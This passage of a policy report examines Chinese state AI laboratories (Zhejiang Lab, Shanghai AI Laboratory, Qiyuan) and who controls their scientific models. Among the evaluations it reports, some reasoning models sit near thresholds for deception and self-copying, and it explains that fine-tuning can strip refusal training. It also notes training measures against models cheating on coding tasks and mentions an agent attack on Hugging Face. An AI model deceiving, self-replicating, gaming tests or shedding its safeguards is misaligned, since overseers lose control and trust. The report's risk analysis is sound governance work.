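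Shi Junhui, the centre's deputy director, told China Youth Daily (*三体计算星座*, 2026) that leading language models were still far from solving specialist scientific problems reliably because they had mostly learned from people's descriptions of science. He therefore wanted to train models directly on scientific data. The centre estimates that 75 per cent of the information in geology is not text. Shi's assessment already looks too pessimistic for subjects such as mathematics, where models trained largely on text have solved famous open problems, but it may still be fair for work with raw spectra or seismic recordings.

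The 021 Science Foundation Model is supposed to be the general base for this work. Xinhua Silk Road lists it among "open-source foundation models", and the centre presents it, GeoGPT and OneAstronomy as "public technological products". Neither source gives the 021 model's size, training data or test results. The centre also gives no test results or release terms for OneAstronomy, so an outsider can assess only GeoGPT in any detail from these accounts.

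In January 2026 the laboratory and BGI Research, part of a large Chinese genomics group, announced Genos-10B, an open-source model of the human genome. It has 10 billion parameters and was trained on long stretches of DNA from Chinese and other populations, according to *Zhejiang Lab, BGI launch Genos-10B to decode genome's 'dark matter'* (2026), an article on a Hangzhou government website. The "dark matter" is the more than 98 per cent of human DNA that does not code for proteins, which scientists understand poorly.

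Zhejiang Lab is evidently willing to publish models in biology, the field where the concerns in section 1 about dangerous answers apply most directly, though a model of human DNA is probably not very useful for designing a pathogen. If a later version could do more than read human genomes, someone would have to decide whether to publish it, and BGI would presumably already have a copy.

### The GeoGPT Governance Committee

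GeoGPT has an outside committee to oversee it, which makes it a small working example of custody. The project began in 2022 at the request of Deep-time Digital Earth, an international programme for sharing geological data. The programme's sponsor, the International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS), a worldwide association of geological organisations, had doubts about GeoGPT. At a meeting in London in July 2024, participants asked for openness about its funding and "potential government control", according to IUGS notes (2024). The chair's draft recommendations allowed development to continue but not a public launch, which would first require approval of the nature of the union's involvement.

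*GeoGPT: An Update*, by Ludden and colleagues, reports that the union and GeoGPT's managers then agreed to separate the model from the programme. Zhejiang Lab took over, and it formed the Governance Committee in December 2024. The union suspended Deep-time Digital Earth early in 2025. So in mid-2024 the union, an international scientific body, had some influence over whether GeoGPT launched, but it no longer had a formal role when the model launched in April 2025.

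The committee's chairs are John Ludden, a former president of the union, and Richard Chuchla, who heads an energy consultancy in the United States. Ludden had chaired the union's review of Deep-time Digital Earth, and he gave up his seat on the union's executive in early 2025 to avoid a conflict of interest. By July 2026 the committee had seven members, from the United States, Britain, France, Canada, Brazil and elsewhere.

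House (2025), in *GeoGPT: Building a Governance Framework for Trustworthy AI in Geological Sciences*, describes the committee's role broadly, as providing "strategic direction", and lists procedures for assessing risk and bias and ways for the public and experts to take part. Xinhua Silk Road credits the committee with supervising GeoGPT's worldwide opening and the release of its weights, which is doubtful. At most, Chuchla and Ludden supervised the launch, since in May 2025, a month after the opening, they were still recruiting members and expected the full committee to hold its first meeting in June.

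The same letter, *Clarifications around GeoGPT use, independence and governance*, shows why the committee probably cannot bind the laboratory. Chuchla and Ludden call it independent, but it reports to an executive committee made up of Wang Jian and other managers, whose decisions it is supposed to oversee. Neither they nor House nor Xinhua mention any power to block a release, read the service's records or publish findings over the managers' objections. If Wang rejected the committee's advice, its members could resign and complain in public. That would embarrass the laboratory and put real pressure on it, because GeoGPT needs the trust of foreign geologists, but the pressure would be much weaker for a secret model with no foreign users.

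Outside critics may have had as much effect as the committee. Before April 2025 the terms of service gave Zhejiang Lab an "irrevocable perpetual, unrestricted global license" to store and use whatever users typed. Paul Cleverley, a geoscientist at Robert Gordon University in Scotland and a persistent critic of GeoGPT, attacked the terms in a letter to *Geoscientist*. He reported in a second letter, *GeoGPT: Data Security Risks*, that the laboratory had since changed them. Chuchla and Ludden had meanwhile denied that users were giving up rights to their data, and written that the online service did not keep what users uploaded. This may well have been true under the new terms, but the wording Cleverley quoted shows he had good reason to complain about the old ones. The terms also matter commercially, because a mining company's questions could reveal where it plans to drill.

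Digital Watch reported in *Geologists voice concerns about potential censorship and bias in Chinese AI chatbot* that GeoGPT's terms forbid content that undermines national security or incites subversion, in line with Chinese law. Chuchla and Ludden replied that foreign users could choose a non-Chinese base model. But Cleverley and colleagues documented a case in which the service replaced an answer citing peer-reviewed research on state censorship with a refusal. If the filter acts after the model has written its answer, changing the base model would not help. The laboratory discloses that it filters politically sensitive content but does not fully explain how, so an auditor cannot tell whether the filter ever removes answers about ordinary geology.

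Cleverley and colleagues also doubt that GeoGPT is really separate from Deep-time Digital Earth. An agreement commits the programme and the laboratory to develop and promote GeoGPT together and lets GeoGPT's representatives attend the programme's governance meetings. GeoGPT's executive team includes programme staff and Alibaba Cloud executives. The study concludes, fairly cautiously, that nobody outside can currently verify that GeoGPT is independent of Chinese state interests. Cleverley was already a party to the dispute, but the committee's own co-chairs are the source for the reporting line to Wang.

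Even if the committee had a veto, it could apply it only to future versions and the online service, because the current weights are already published. A committee with real custody would need a contract or law, in place before the first release, that barred the laboratory from copying or releasing the weights without the committee's vote.

### The Three-Body computing constellation

Zhejiang Lab's other large project runs AI models on satellites. Ordinary observation satellites send their images to the ground for analysis, but ground stations and bandwidth are so limited that less than a tenth of the useful data arrives. A satellite with its own AI computer can analyse an image in orbit and send only the result. The laboratory named its satellite constellation after the three-body problem in physics, the difficulty of predicting how three objects move under each other's gravity, to represent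 many partners working together.

The first 12 satellites were launched on a Long March 2D rocket on 14 May 2025. By February 2026, after nearly nine months of tests, the laboratory had run ten AI models in orbit and linked six of the satellites together, according to *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough*, an article on a Hangzhou government website. The two largest models, one for images of the ground and one for astronomy, had 8 billion parameters each. In November 2025 the ground-imaging model surveyed 189 square kilometres of north-west China and identified stadiums and bridges under heavy snow. The astronomy model classified gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes of high-energy radiation from space, with 99 per cent accuracy.

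Most of the published computing figures fit together, although they look inconsistent at first. *把AI送入近地轨道，让算力在星辰间流转* (戴, 2026, Zhejiang Online) reports that the most powerful of the first 12 satellites can perform 744 trillion operations a second. Twelve satellites of that kind would reach about 8.9 peta-operations a second (a peta-operation is 10^15 operations). *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* gives a total of only 5 peta-operations a second for all 12, so the average satellite has a bit more than half the power of the best one.

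The laboratory plans about 1,000 satellites that would together perform 10^18 operations a second (1,000 peta-operations). Each would need to average 1,000 trillion operations a second, about a third more than today's best satellite and 2.4 times today's average. Better chips could provide that by 2032. The February article gives the planned total as "100 quintillion" operations, a hundred times higher. This is probably a translation error, because the Chinese phrase in 戴's article begins with the character for "hundred" but means 10^18.

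Even the finished constellation would have roughly the same nominal speed as Peng Cheng's Cloud Brain II, and this comparison may overstate the satellites' speed if their figures are for less precise arithmetic. The first 12 satellites together have about 0.5 per cent of that speed, which is enough to run small models but far too little to train or serve a frontier one.

Progress since then has been mixed. The number of models in orbit had doubled to 20 by July 2026. In June, an article on the news site Sina described the constellation as the first of its kind to link all the satellites in an orbit, which would be an advance on linking six. On 24 July a rocket launched two more satellites. One carries a graphics processor from the Chinese chip company MetaX, and the other carries weather models that should cut forecasting time from hours to minutes.

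But the laboratory has launched far fewer satellites than it planned. Science and Technology Daily's *'Three-Body Computing Constellation' Conquers Limits* (2025) reported that in May 2025 the laboratory expected to have more than 50 in place by the end of that year and about 100 by 2027. At the end of July 2026, 戴 saw "more than ten" on the control room display. The target of 100 by 2027 still stands, but the laboratory would need to launch much faster to meet it.

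The laboratory's partner ADA Space, a satellite company, may supply some of them. On 13 November 2026 it finished five more computing satellites for launch in the near future, according to IT之家's *国星宇航“星算”计划 03 组卫星下线、近期择机发射，目标 2800 颗算力卫星组网* (2026). These belong to the company's own plan for 2,800 satellites. The company counts the launch of 14 May 2025 as the first group of that plan, so it and the laboratory apparently both count the same 12 satellites. It isn't clear whether the new five will count towards the laboratory's total.

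The double counting follows from the laboratory's policy of not making or owning satellites. It relies on companies and universities for them, so its models run on machines it doesn't own. Engineers can replace those models by radio, so whoever controls the link to a satellite can control what runs on it. A computer in orbit is nearly impossible to steal or inspect.

Wang also wants to open the constellation to researchers and companies around the world through the Olive Leaf Plan. With 1,000 satellites, one would pass over any point on Earth about every three minutes. Armed forces would find such frequent coverage useful, and Zhejiang Online mentions "security situational awareness" among the possible uses of the weather models. This suggests a military tie only by inference from dual-use technology, which is the weakest grade of evidence.

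### "Shared Labs, Shared Harm"

The most detailed accusations against the laboratory are in *Shared Labs, Shared Harm*, which the consultancy Strategy Risks and the Human Rights Foundation released on 8 December 2025. It covers Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI), which is separate from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Strategy Risks found that the two institutes had written about 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020. In its announcement, the Human Rights Foundation did not give a figure for each institute or explain how Strategy Risks searched for the papers.

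The 3,000 figure counts joint papers, apparently on any subject, so a paper on galaxies would count as much as one on facial recognition. Some retellings narrowed the group of co-authors, as when Spectator Australia changed "overseas" researchers to "western" ones. The total shows that the two institutes work a lot with foreigners, but only the individual cases can show whether this helped surveillance.

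SAIRI has the best-documented ties to surveillance. Its director since 2020, Lu Jun, came from China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, the state company that built a policing system used for mass detention in Xinjiang. SAIRI also works with the Ministry of Public Security. Its papers acknowledge funding from the US National Science Foundation 13 times, the National Institutes of Health three times and the Office of Naval Research once.

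The announcement gives two main examples for Zhejiang Lab. The University of Bath listed the laboratory as an international partner in CAMERA 2.0, a programme that had $13 million of British public money and included work on recognising people by how they walk. The laboratory also worked on software that tracks several moving objects at once, in research that the announcement links to Carnegie Mellon University and to US science and navy funding. The consultancy describes this software as suitable for "protest monitoring and smart-city policing".

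Both techniques are useful to police, and Chinese police use gait recognition when they can't see a face. But the announcement doesn't identify a police force that uses anything Zhejiang Lab made. It also concedes that foreign funders rarely name Chinese laboratories as direct recipients of grants. The alleged benefit is mostly the knowledge the laboratory's researchers gained by working on the papers.

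The announcement contains no replies from the universities. It criticises ethics institutes at Oxford, Cambridge and MIT for making no statements, and reports that only two of about 30 such centres publicly condemned Chinese abuses of AI between 2020 and 2025. Strategy Risks wants human rights checks before such partnerships begin and full disclosure of them afterwards.

The announcement's most important claim for custody is that Zhejiang Lab "partners with six People's Liberation Army institutes". It doesn't name them or describe the work. If the claim is right, Zhejiang Lab has middle-grade military ties, through partners, as Peng Cheng does. The names would matter because a joint paper with a military hospital is very different from a joint project with a weapons institute.

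## Shanghai AI Laboratory: open release and testing for dangerous abilities

Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes scientific models, as Zhejiang Lab does. It also tests AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. A custodian of a powerful scientific model would need people who can do both kinds of work. But the laboratory gives many of its scientific models away, and there is little public evidence that it tests them for dangerous abilities first.

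### A developer that helps to write the standards

The laboratory opened in 2020 with the backing of the Shanghai city government. Its first director was Tang Xiao'ou, who had founded SenseTime, a company best known for facial recognition. Tang died in 2023, and the director is now Zhou Bowen, a computer scientist who also works at Tsinghua University. The laboratory is separate from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which has well-documented ties to surveillance.

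In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) point out that the laboratory might be asked to judge its rivals' models, even though it builds its own, has government support and runs partly as a business. The commercial work presumably brings in money besides the government's, but it also gives the laboratory a reason to go easy on its own models.

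In 2023 the government gave the laboratory the lead in developing national standards for large models. According to MERICS, participants include the companies named in section 1, the security company Qihoo 360, the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile and the speech software maker iFlytek.

Zhou also chairs the AI safety group of TC260, the committee that drafts China's main AI safety standards, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI. His vice-chairs include officials from the national computer emergency centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the group's first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

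TC260 also publishes a general framework for governing AI safety and issued its third version in September 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, guided work on the previous version. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the laboratory, explained that version in a commentary on the regulator's website. China Daily (2025) reported that he saw a "major leap" from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

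All this gives the laboratory influence over the rules, but apparently no power to enforce them. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that it can demand to test models from Alibaba, DeepSeek or other companies before release, or that regulators automatically act on its findings. They also report that Chinese regulators have worried mostly about politically sensitive content and much less about weapons. That may be changing. AI Safety in China reported in September 2026 that the AI regulator had flagged risks from AI in biology and from loss of control.

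### The Intern models

The laboratory released Intern-S1, the first of its large scientific models, in mid-2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the model for any purpose. The laboratory trained the model on more than 2.5 trillion tokens (word fragments and similar units) of scientific data, according to *Intern-S1* (2025).

Its successor, Intern-S1-Pro, which the laboratory published on 4 February 2026, is about four times as large, with a trillion parameters. The network contains blocks called "experts", and a component called a router picks eight of them for each token, so only about 22 billion parameters are in use at a time. The model therefore needs much less computation than its size suggests, although the computer still has to store all of it. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026)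 compares the design to having 512 top experts from various fields on standby and calling on the best eight, which is slightly misleading because the blocks need not correspond to human subjects.

To build Intern-S1-Pro, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) copied the best-trained blocks of Intern-S1 into eight groups and had the router choose one block from each group, so that every processor got an equal share of the work. They then trained the model on another 6 trillion tokens of text and images.

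For the scientific part, the team cut figures out of papers in the life sciences, chemistry, earth science and materials science. Published captions seldom describe what a figure looks like, so the team used other AI models to write new ones. The figures and captions came to about 270 billion tokens. The team also turned entries from chemical databases into ordinary sentences. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempted many problems and the training software rewarded the better answers.

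The laboratory compared Intern-S1-Pro with two leading company models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Higher scores are better on all these tests.

| Test | Subject | Intern-S1-Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciReasoner | Reasoning in many sciences | 55.5 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Biology-Instruction | DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 52.5 | 10.2 | 12.0 |
| Mol-Instructions | Biological molecules | 48.8 | 12.3 | 34.6 |
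| SmolInstruct | Small molecules | 74.8 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| MatBench | Properties of materials | 72.8 | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| MicroVQA | Microscope images | 63.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 86.6 | 85.9 | 89.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 74.3 | 87.7 | 86.9 |

Intern-S1-Pro led by the most on SciReasoner and Biology-Instruction, two tests that members of its team had helped to create. It had also trained on data from the Biology-Instruction project, while the company models had probably trained much less on questions of this kind. Gemini 3 Pro did better on microscope images and general knowledge, and both company models were clearly better at programming. Intern-S1-Pro was therefore probably excellent at certain specialised tasks but not better at science overall, and companies have released much stronger models since.

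Zou and colleagues also compared Intern-S1-Pro with an older specialist model trained on the same biological data. Intern-S1-Pro did better on 17 of 21 tasks and averaged 52 points to the specialist's 39. The large general model evidently learned more from the same data, so the data alone are a poor guide to how capable or dangerous a scientific model will be.

By August 2026 the laboratory had moved on to Intern-S2-Preview. Anyone can download a version with 35 billion parameters, and InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face has instructions for running it. The technical report, *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), mainly covers a version with 397 billion parameters. The laboratory compares this larger version with other open models, which suggests that it has published the weights or plans to.

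The team wanted Intern-S2-Preview to carry out long research tasks as well as answer single questions. The model trained on public collections of more than 200,000 programming and computer tasks, using real tools in an isolated environment. It also learned to read scientific pages as images, and the larger version can forecast the next values in a series of measurements. The laboratory reports competitive or leading results on several scientific tests.

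### Red lines and yellow lines

The laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and a second version in July 2026. They set thresholds for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts the scheme to models that anyone can download. Concordia AI wrote this companion, which came out in November 2026, with the Chinese developer Z.AI. Two lines divide models into three zones. The red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and the yellow line is an early warning.

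- In the green zone, a developer can release the model with standard precautions.
- In the yellow zone, the developer needs stronger safeguards and authorisation. For an open-weight model this means releasing it in stages or only to approved users.
- In the red zone, the developer suspends or postpones the release, and may have to restrict development too.

To place a model in a zone, an assessor considers where it will run, who might do harm with it, what it can do without its safeguards, and how well society could cope with the harm. For example, a country whose DNA suppliers check every order for dangerous sequences can tolerate a more capable biology model than one whose suppliers don't. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. That is reasonable, but two honest assessors could then put the same model in different zones.

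### The evaluations of 2025 and 2026

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applied the first version of the framework to leading models of the time in seven areas. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or AI research outside human control. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and some reasoning models were in the yellow zone for deception or copying themselves.

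Concordia AI ran the biology and chemistry tests, and the results were less reassuring. The team could not rule out that most of the models were already in the yellow zone. The tests therefore failed to show that the models were safe. They also fell well short of proving danger, and the team wanted a more detailed study of how an attacker might use a model before drawing a firmer conclusion.

Those results are now old. In August 2026, AI Safety in China reported that the risk indices on Concordia AI's own monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

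The laboratory updated its evaluations in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (15 February 2026). It made the cyberattack scenarios more complex, measured how well newly released language models persuade one another, and studied how AI agents can go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools. The update covers five areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It omits biology and chemistry, although the first round left the most doubt about them.

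### Testing the laboratory's own models

The update came eleven days after the laboratory published Intern-S1-Pro, a model with special training in biology and chemistry. Zou and colleagues report its scores on more than 20 tests of ability but none on a test for dangerous abilities. The laboratory may have run such tests privately, and would have good reason to keep the details of a biological weapons test secret. But it could have kept those details secret and still stated that it had run the tests, and the technical report contains no such statement.

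The Intern-S2-Preview team took some precautions in training, removing unsafe workflows from one set of practice tasks and blocking the model's access to the answers to coding tasks so that it could not cheat. These steps affect what the model learns, but measuring what it could help someone with bad intentions do would take a separate test.

The missing test matters because, based on the 2025 results, most general-purpose models might already have been in the yellow zone for biology, and a larger one with extra scientific training might have been there too. The 2025 framework called for controlled deployment in that zone, which is hard to reconcile with putting the weights on the internet. The laboratory could reply that predicting how brightly a protein glows, one of the tasks at which Intern-S1-Pro excels, is very different from making a weapon. It may well be right, but high scores on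 ordinary biology tasks don't show whether the model has dangerous abilities.

The laboratory is unusually well placed to test its own models for dangerous abilities, and it probably has the skill to do so. Outside evaluators often have to query a model through an online service, but the laboratory's staff can examine the weights directly and retrain the model to see how dangerous it could become. They already run OpenCompass, a system that covers hundreds of tests, and AI45Lab, the laboratory's safety programme, offers a toolkit with more than 25 safety datasets.

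Shanghai AI Laboratory has no obvious outsider who could make it run tests for dangerous abilities. Concordia AI has relevant experience, but it is also a partner in the framework, and nothing suggests that it could stop a release. Even GeoGPT, Zhejiang Lab's much less worrying geology model, has an outside committee, though a weak one.

### What a threshold can do once the weights are public

Most precautions for the yellow zone work only while the developer controls the model and can check who the users are, filter questions and answers, and watch where the model runs. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can do none of these things after it publishes the weights.

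The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which is easy to remove. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, undid it with a small number of harmful examples. Other researchers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models, but fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples brought some of it back. Users don't need to know how to do this themselves, because a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and publish the modified model for everyone.

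Tse and colleagues therefore recommend lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones. They also want developers to simulate the worst case before release by retraining the model to be as dangerous as possible and testing the result. If a developer discovers after release that an open model belongs in the red zone, it cannot withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. Others can still improve society's defences, for instance by screening DNA orders more strictly.

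Filtering the training data is more durable, because a few examples can't restore knowledge that the model never had. But papers on how viruses infect cells are useful to both vaccine researchers and attackers, so a filter strict enough to stop attackers would make a scientific model less useful for research. A user could also give the filtered model the missing papers.

Size offers some protection, since few people can run a very large model. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, Intern-S1-Pro would need about 2,000 gigabytes of memory. The small Intern-S2-Preview would need about 70, which a single large AI processor can hold. According to BestHub's *Open‑Source 35B Intern‑S2‑Preview Rivals Trillion‑Parameter Models on Scientific Benchmarks*, the laboratory released the small model on 15 May 2026, and it performs about as well on scientific tasks as models with a trillion parameters.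 If that is right, size limited access to this level of scientific ability for little more than three months.

One part of the Intern-S2-Preview project could help a custodian. The laboratory can attach a small extra model, called a Memory Decoder, that holds knowledge of one subject. At each step both models give a probability to every possible next token, and a router blends them:

p = (1 − λ) × p(main model) + λ × p(memory)

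The router sets λ between 0 and 1 and is trained to set it higher when the question falls within the memory's subject. A biology memory with 4 billion parameters raised the 397-billion-parameter model's score on the Biology-Instruction tests from 56.92 to 60.32.

The laboratory could in principle publish the main model and withhold a sensitive memory. Tse and colleagues mention other research on separating abilities into modules that a developer can withhold, though that research has so far been small in scale. The gain of 3.4 points suggests that most of the biology is still in the main model. A capable outsider could also train a new memory for any main model the laboratory published.

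### The argument over open release

The general case for publishing weights is strong. Independent researchers can use them to look for flaws, check a developer's claims, and do some research on how models work internally that would otherwise be impossible. A hospital can run an open model on patient records that must not leave the building. A university with little money can adapt one to a local language or a neglected disease. Tse and colleagues also argue that open models stop a few rich companies and countries from having all the power over AI.

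The argument about power is especially persuasive when the developer is a state laboratory, because a foreign chemist who downloads the model doesn't have to rely on the laboratory for access or share questions with it.

Open models can also help defenders. Graylin and colleagues cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, when defenders used Z.AI's open GLM-5.2 model after an American company's model refused to help.

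Supporters of open release also argue that publishing a model adds little danger if people can already get something similar elsewhere. This is often true, but it is hard to reconcile with the laboratory's claim that Intern-S1-Pro is better than the leading company models at several biological and chemical tasks. If the model offers abilities that people can't get elsewhere, publishing it could add to the danger as well as the benefit, and if it doesn't, scientists gain less from having it.

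The main argument against open release is that nobody can undo it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends that, where harm would be severe and hard to reverse, developers evaluate a model before deployment and keep some means of intervening afterwards. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of those means, so it has to evaluate the model much more thoroughly. Small risks can also add up over many releases, even when each looks acceptable on its own.

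Science would probably have lost little if the laboratory had held Intern-S1-Pro back for a few months to test it for biological and chemical dangers. Z.AI did something similar with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, more people then got access through an online service, and the company planned to publish the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Publishing the weights is still irreversible, but a staged release gives the developer time to change its mind first. A state laboratory could do the same with a biology model, using vetted biologists as the first testers.

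Beijing may eventually make part of this decision. Xi Jinping put openness at the centre of China's AI strategy in his speech at the 2026 conference, and the heads of Chinese AI developers told Graylin that they were under no government pressure to keep weights private. But Reuters and the Financial Times reported the same month that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Such controls might prevent foreigners from obtaining the best Chinese models, but they would not by themselves require anyone to test those models for biological dangers.

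## Qiyuan Laboratory: research under a military director

Qiyuan Laboratory, which a PLA general was directing in 2025, is in Haidian, the Beijing district that contains much of the Zhongguancun technology zone. Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes its models along with long technical reports, but outsiders know about Qiyuan mostly from job advertisements, university admission notices and a speech by the general. These sources are enough to show what kind of institution it is, but they are much less useful for finding out whether it works for the armed forces.

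### The laboratory's account of itself

Qiyuan trains doctoral students jointly with several universities. In its 2026 notice for applicants with the University of Science and Technology Beijing, it calls itself a national-level "new-type" research institution. The Chinese term also marks it as a public institution, the category that covers state universities and hospitals. "National-level" suggests that it answers to the central government rather than the city of Beijing. But the notice doesn't use the title "national laboratory", so Qiyuan's exact rank is unclear.

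The laboratory's stated mission is to embody the will of the state, carry out the state's mission and represent the country's highest standard. The Jamestown Foundation quotes a slightly longer version and treats it as a sign of a prominent role in defence technology, though the slogan doesn't mention defence. Qiyuan also counts itself among China's "national strategic science and technology forces", but so does Peng Cheng, and the Chinese word translated as "forces" can equally mean "strengths". These descriptions support only a weak inference that Qiyuan does military work.

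A September 2024 notice for students at Harbin Institute of Technology describes the buildings and equipment in more detail. Qiyuan has nearly 100,000 square metres of floor space, about two-thirds as much as Peng Cheng reported for its offices. It has one platform for computing and another for designing and testing micro- and nano-scale systems, which would include chips and very small sensors. Its research covers the theory of AI, hardware and software, complete intelligent systems, and testing and standards. Neither notice gives the speed of its computers, so it is hard to tell whether Qiyuan could train a very large model without borrowing machines.

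The staff figure of 1,000 to 2,000 comes from the laboratory's page on Liepin, a Chinese recruitment site. It is probably a size bracket that the site offers to employers, so it is only rough. It is plausible given the building's size, which would allow 50 to 100 square metres per employee.

Neither notice contains a budget, but the Harbin notice says students will work on the laboratory's "long-term, stable" research tasks for the state, which suggests steady central funding. If so, Qiyuan depends less than Peng Cheng or Zhejiang Lab on the finances of one city or province, and it has fewer funders who might want a copy of a model.

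The evidence that Qiyuan concentrates on language models is fairly good. Its director, Liao Xiangke, told a conference on digital talent in Beijing in November 2024 that they were the laboratory's main focus. The Harbin notice supports this, because four of the seven university supervisors taking students for Qiyuan in 2025 belong to the computing faculty and are known for research on language processing. But neither the notices nor the Jamestown Foundation's article names a model that Qiyuan has trained or gives test scores or terms of release, so these sources don't show how good its models are or who can use them.

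The Jamestown Foundation cites only one paper from Qiyuan, a 2021 study that Qiyuan produced with a laboratory at Tsinghua University and the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research academy. Ban Yanjun, Fang Chao and You Hanlin wrote it for a Chinese management journal. It examines how American national laboratories manage resources that belong to several agencies, and compares Chinese national laboratories with American institutions including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley.

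The paper documents a partnership with a military institution but not military work, since an article on how to run a laboratory has little military use. Its topic is still interesting because it shows that somebody at Qiyuan was thinking early on, with that institution, about how one laboratory can serve several parts of a government.

### The general in charge

The Jamestown Foundation identified Liao as Qiyuan's leader in March 2025 but did not say when he was appointed. As of the end of 2026, it is unclear whether he still holds the post. The 2026 admission notice does not name a director, and there is no known announcement of a successor.

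Chinese law gives the head of a publicly funded laboratory full responsibility for it, but a director who is also a PLA officer must obey the Central Military Commission. If the armed forces asked for a copy of a model, the person with the authority to refuse would be one of their own generals. At Peng Cheng, the known military ties are through partners and researchers, and a civilian director could in theory refuse.

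This is a case of shared personnel, so it is still middle-grade evidence. It doesn't show whether the PLA has given the laboratory any orders, or whether Qiyuan's models have ever run on a military computer. Liao also oversees the Tianhe supercomputers, which would make it easy to arrange for Qiyuan to train its models on them, but this doesn't show that Qiyuan does so.

Most of Qiyuan's paperwork looks civilian. *2025年联合培养博士生专项计划招生章程* (2024), the rules of the University of Science and Technology Beijing (北京科技大学) for an earlier group of students, lists as its basis the policies of the education ministry, the science ministry, the university and Qiyuan itself. In December 2024 the laboratory and the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security held a recruitment event for young scientists from China and abroad. None of the three admission documents mentions the armed forces. So Qiyuan is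 probably a civilian institution on paper, though a military officer heads it. Neither the Jamestown Foundation nor the universities cite a contract or procurement notice linking it to the PLA, which is the kind of record that would move it into the top grade.

### Reading job advertisements

The Jamestown Foundation inferred much of this from job advertisements. It collected Qiyuan's postings on Liepin, noted which skills the laboratory wanted and when, and compared them with university notices and news reports. It also looked for employees on MaiMai, a Chinese professional networking site. This is a sensible way to study an institution that publishes little, because even a secretive employer has to tell applicants roughly what the job involves.

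The foundation's method works best on Qiyuan's brain-computer interface research. It traces a new department there, which it translates as the "bio-intelligence platform", to early 2023. Between June 2022 and February 2025 the laboratory advertised for brain-imaging specialists, for computer scientists and biologists with a background in neuroscience, and for people to run biological experiments. By March 2025 it was seeking interns to work on brain-computer interfaces and a supervisor for an animal testing facility. Nearly three years of related vacancies, together with the animal facility, point to a real programme rather than a one-off hire.

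The programme's size and importance are harder to establish. The foundation thinks Qiyuan may be the Chinese laboratory most focused on brain-computer interfaces, yet Qiyuan's director put language models first, and the Harbin notice does not include brain-computer interfaces among its research fields. The foundation also counts biomedical and mechanical engineering among Qiyuan's research goals for 2025, citing a Harbin page. The September 2024 notice mentions these subjects only as degree disciplines from which the programme might recruit, and all seven places that year were in information engineering, control engineering and computer science. If the foundation relied on this notice or a similar one, it mistook eligible degrees for research goals.

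The programme's military significance is only an inference. Brain implants might one day let soldiers control drones, but patients who have lost the ability to speak need similar devices much sooner. In March 2025 Chinese state media reported that a chip called Beinao-1 could help such patients communicate. Two other Beijing institutions developed it with support from the city government. China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 also listed brain science among seven priority areas of frontier research, so Qiyuan had civilian reasons to enter the field.

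The advertisements are better evidence about the Party. Qiyuan prefers Party members for management and personnel posts, as do many Chinese public bodies, including state universities. The preference still matters for custody, because managers decide who works on a model and personnel officers vet the candidates. Applicants for doctoral places are also assessed on their political attitudes, and graduates are supposed to have the "correct political direction", a stock phrase in Chinese higher education. None of this is evidence of work for the PLA, because the Party controls civilian laboratories as well as military ones.

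The foundation also takes the scarcity of staff profiles as a hint that Qiyuan does sensitive work. The few people it found naming Qiyuan as an employer on MaiMai were nearly all former or junior staff without technical jobs, such as interns and recruiters. The guess is reasonable, but researchers with secure state jobs have less reason to advertise themselves on a networking site than engineers at internet companies do, and the foundation gives no count of profiles for Peng Cheng or Zhejiang Lab. If their researchers are equally hard to find, the missing profiles are weak evidence about Qiyuan in particular. Even if Qiyuan forbids its staff to name it, it could be guarding against commercial rivals or foreign recruiters.

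Vacancies have a more basic weakness as evidence, because they show what an employer wanted but not whether it hired anyone suitable, what that person built or who received the result. A laboratory also chooses which posts to advertise publicly. It could fill the most sensitive ones through partner universities or by borrowing officers from the PLA, so an analyst reading Liepin is most likely to miss the military work that the laboratory most wants to hide.

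The doctoral programme brings people from universities into Qiyuan's research. Students normally spend no more than a year on courses at their university, then move to the laboratory for the rest of a four-year degree and work directly on major state research tasks. They have a supervisor at each institution. Qiyuan hires the best of them afterwards, and the others look for jobs elsewhere. Each of the notices offers only about seven places, but the laboratory reports having more than 50 supervisors from Tsinghua and other partner universities. A custodian with a secret model would have to keep many of these people away from it, or accept that some would leave knowing how it works.

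### Designated defence laboratories

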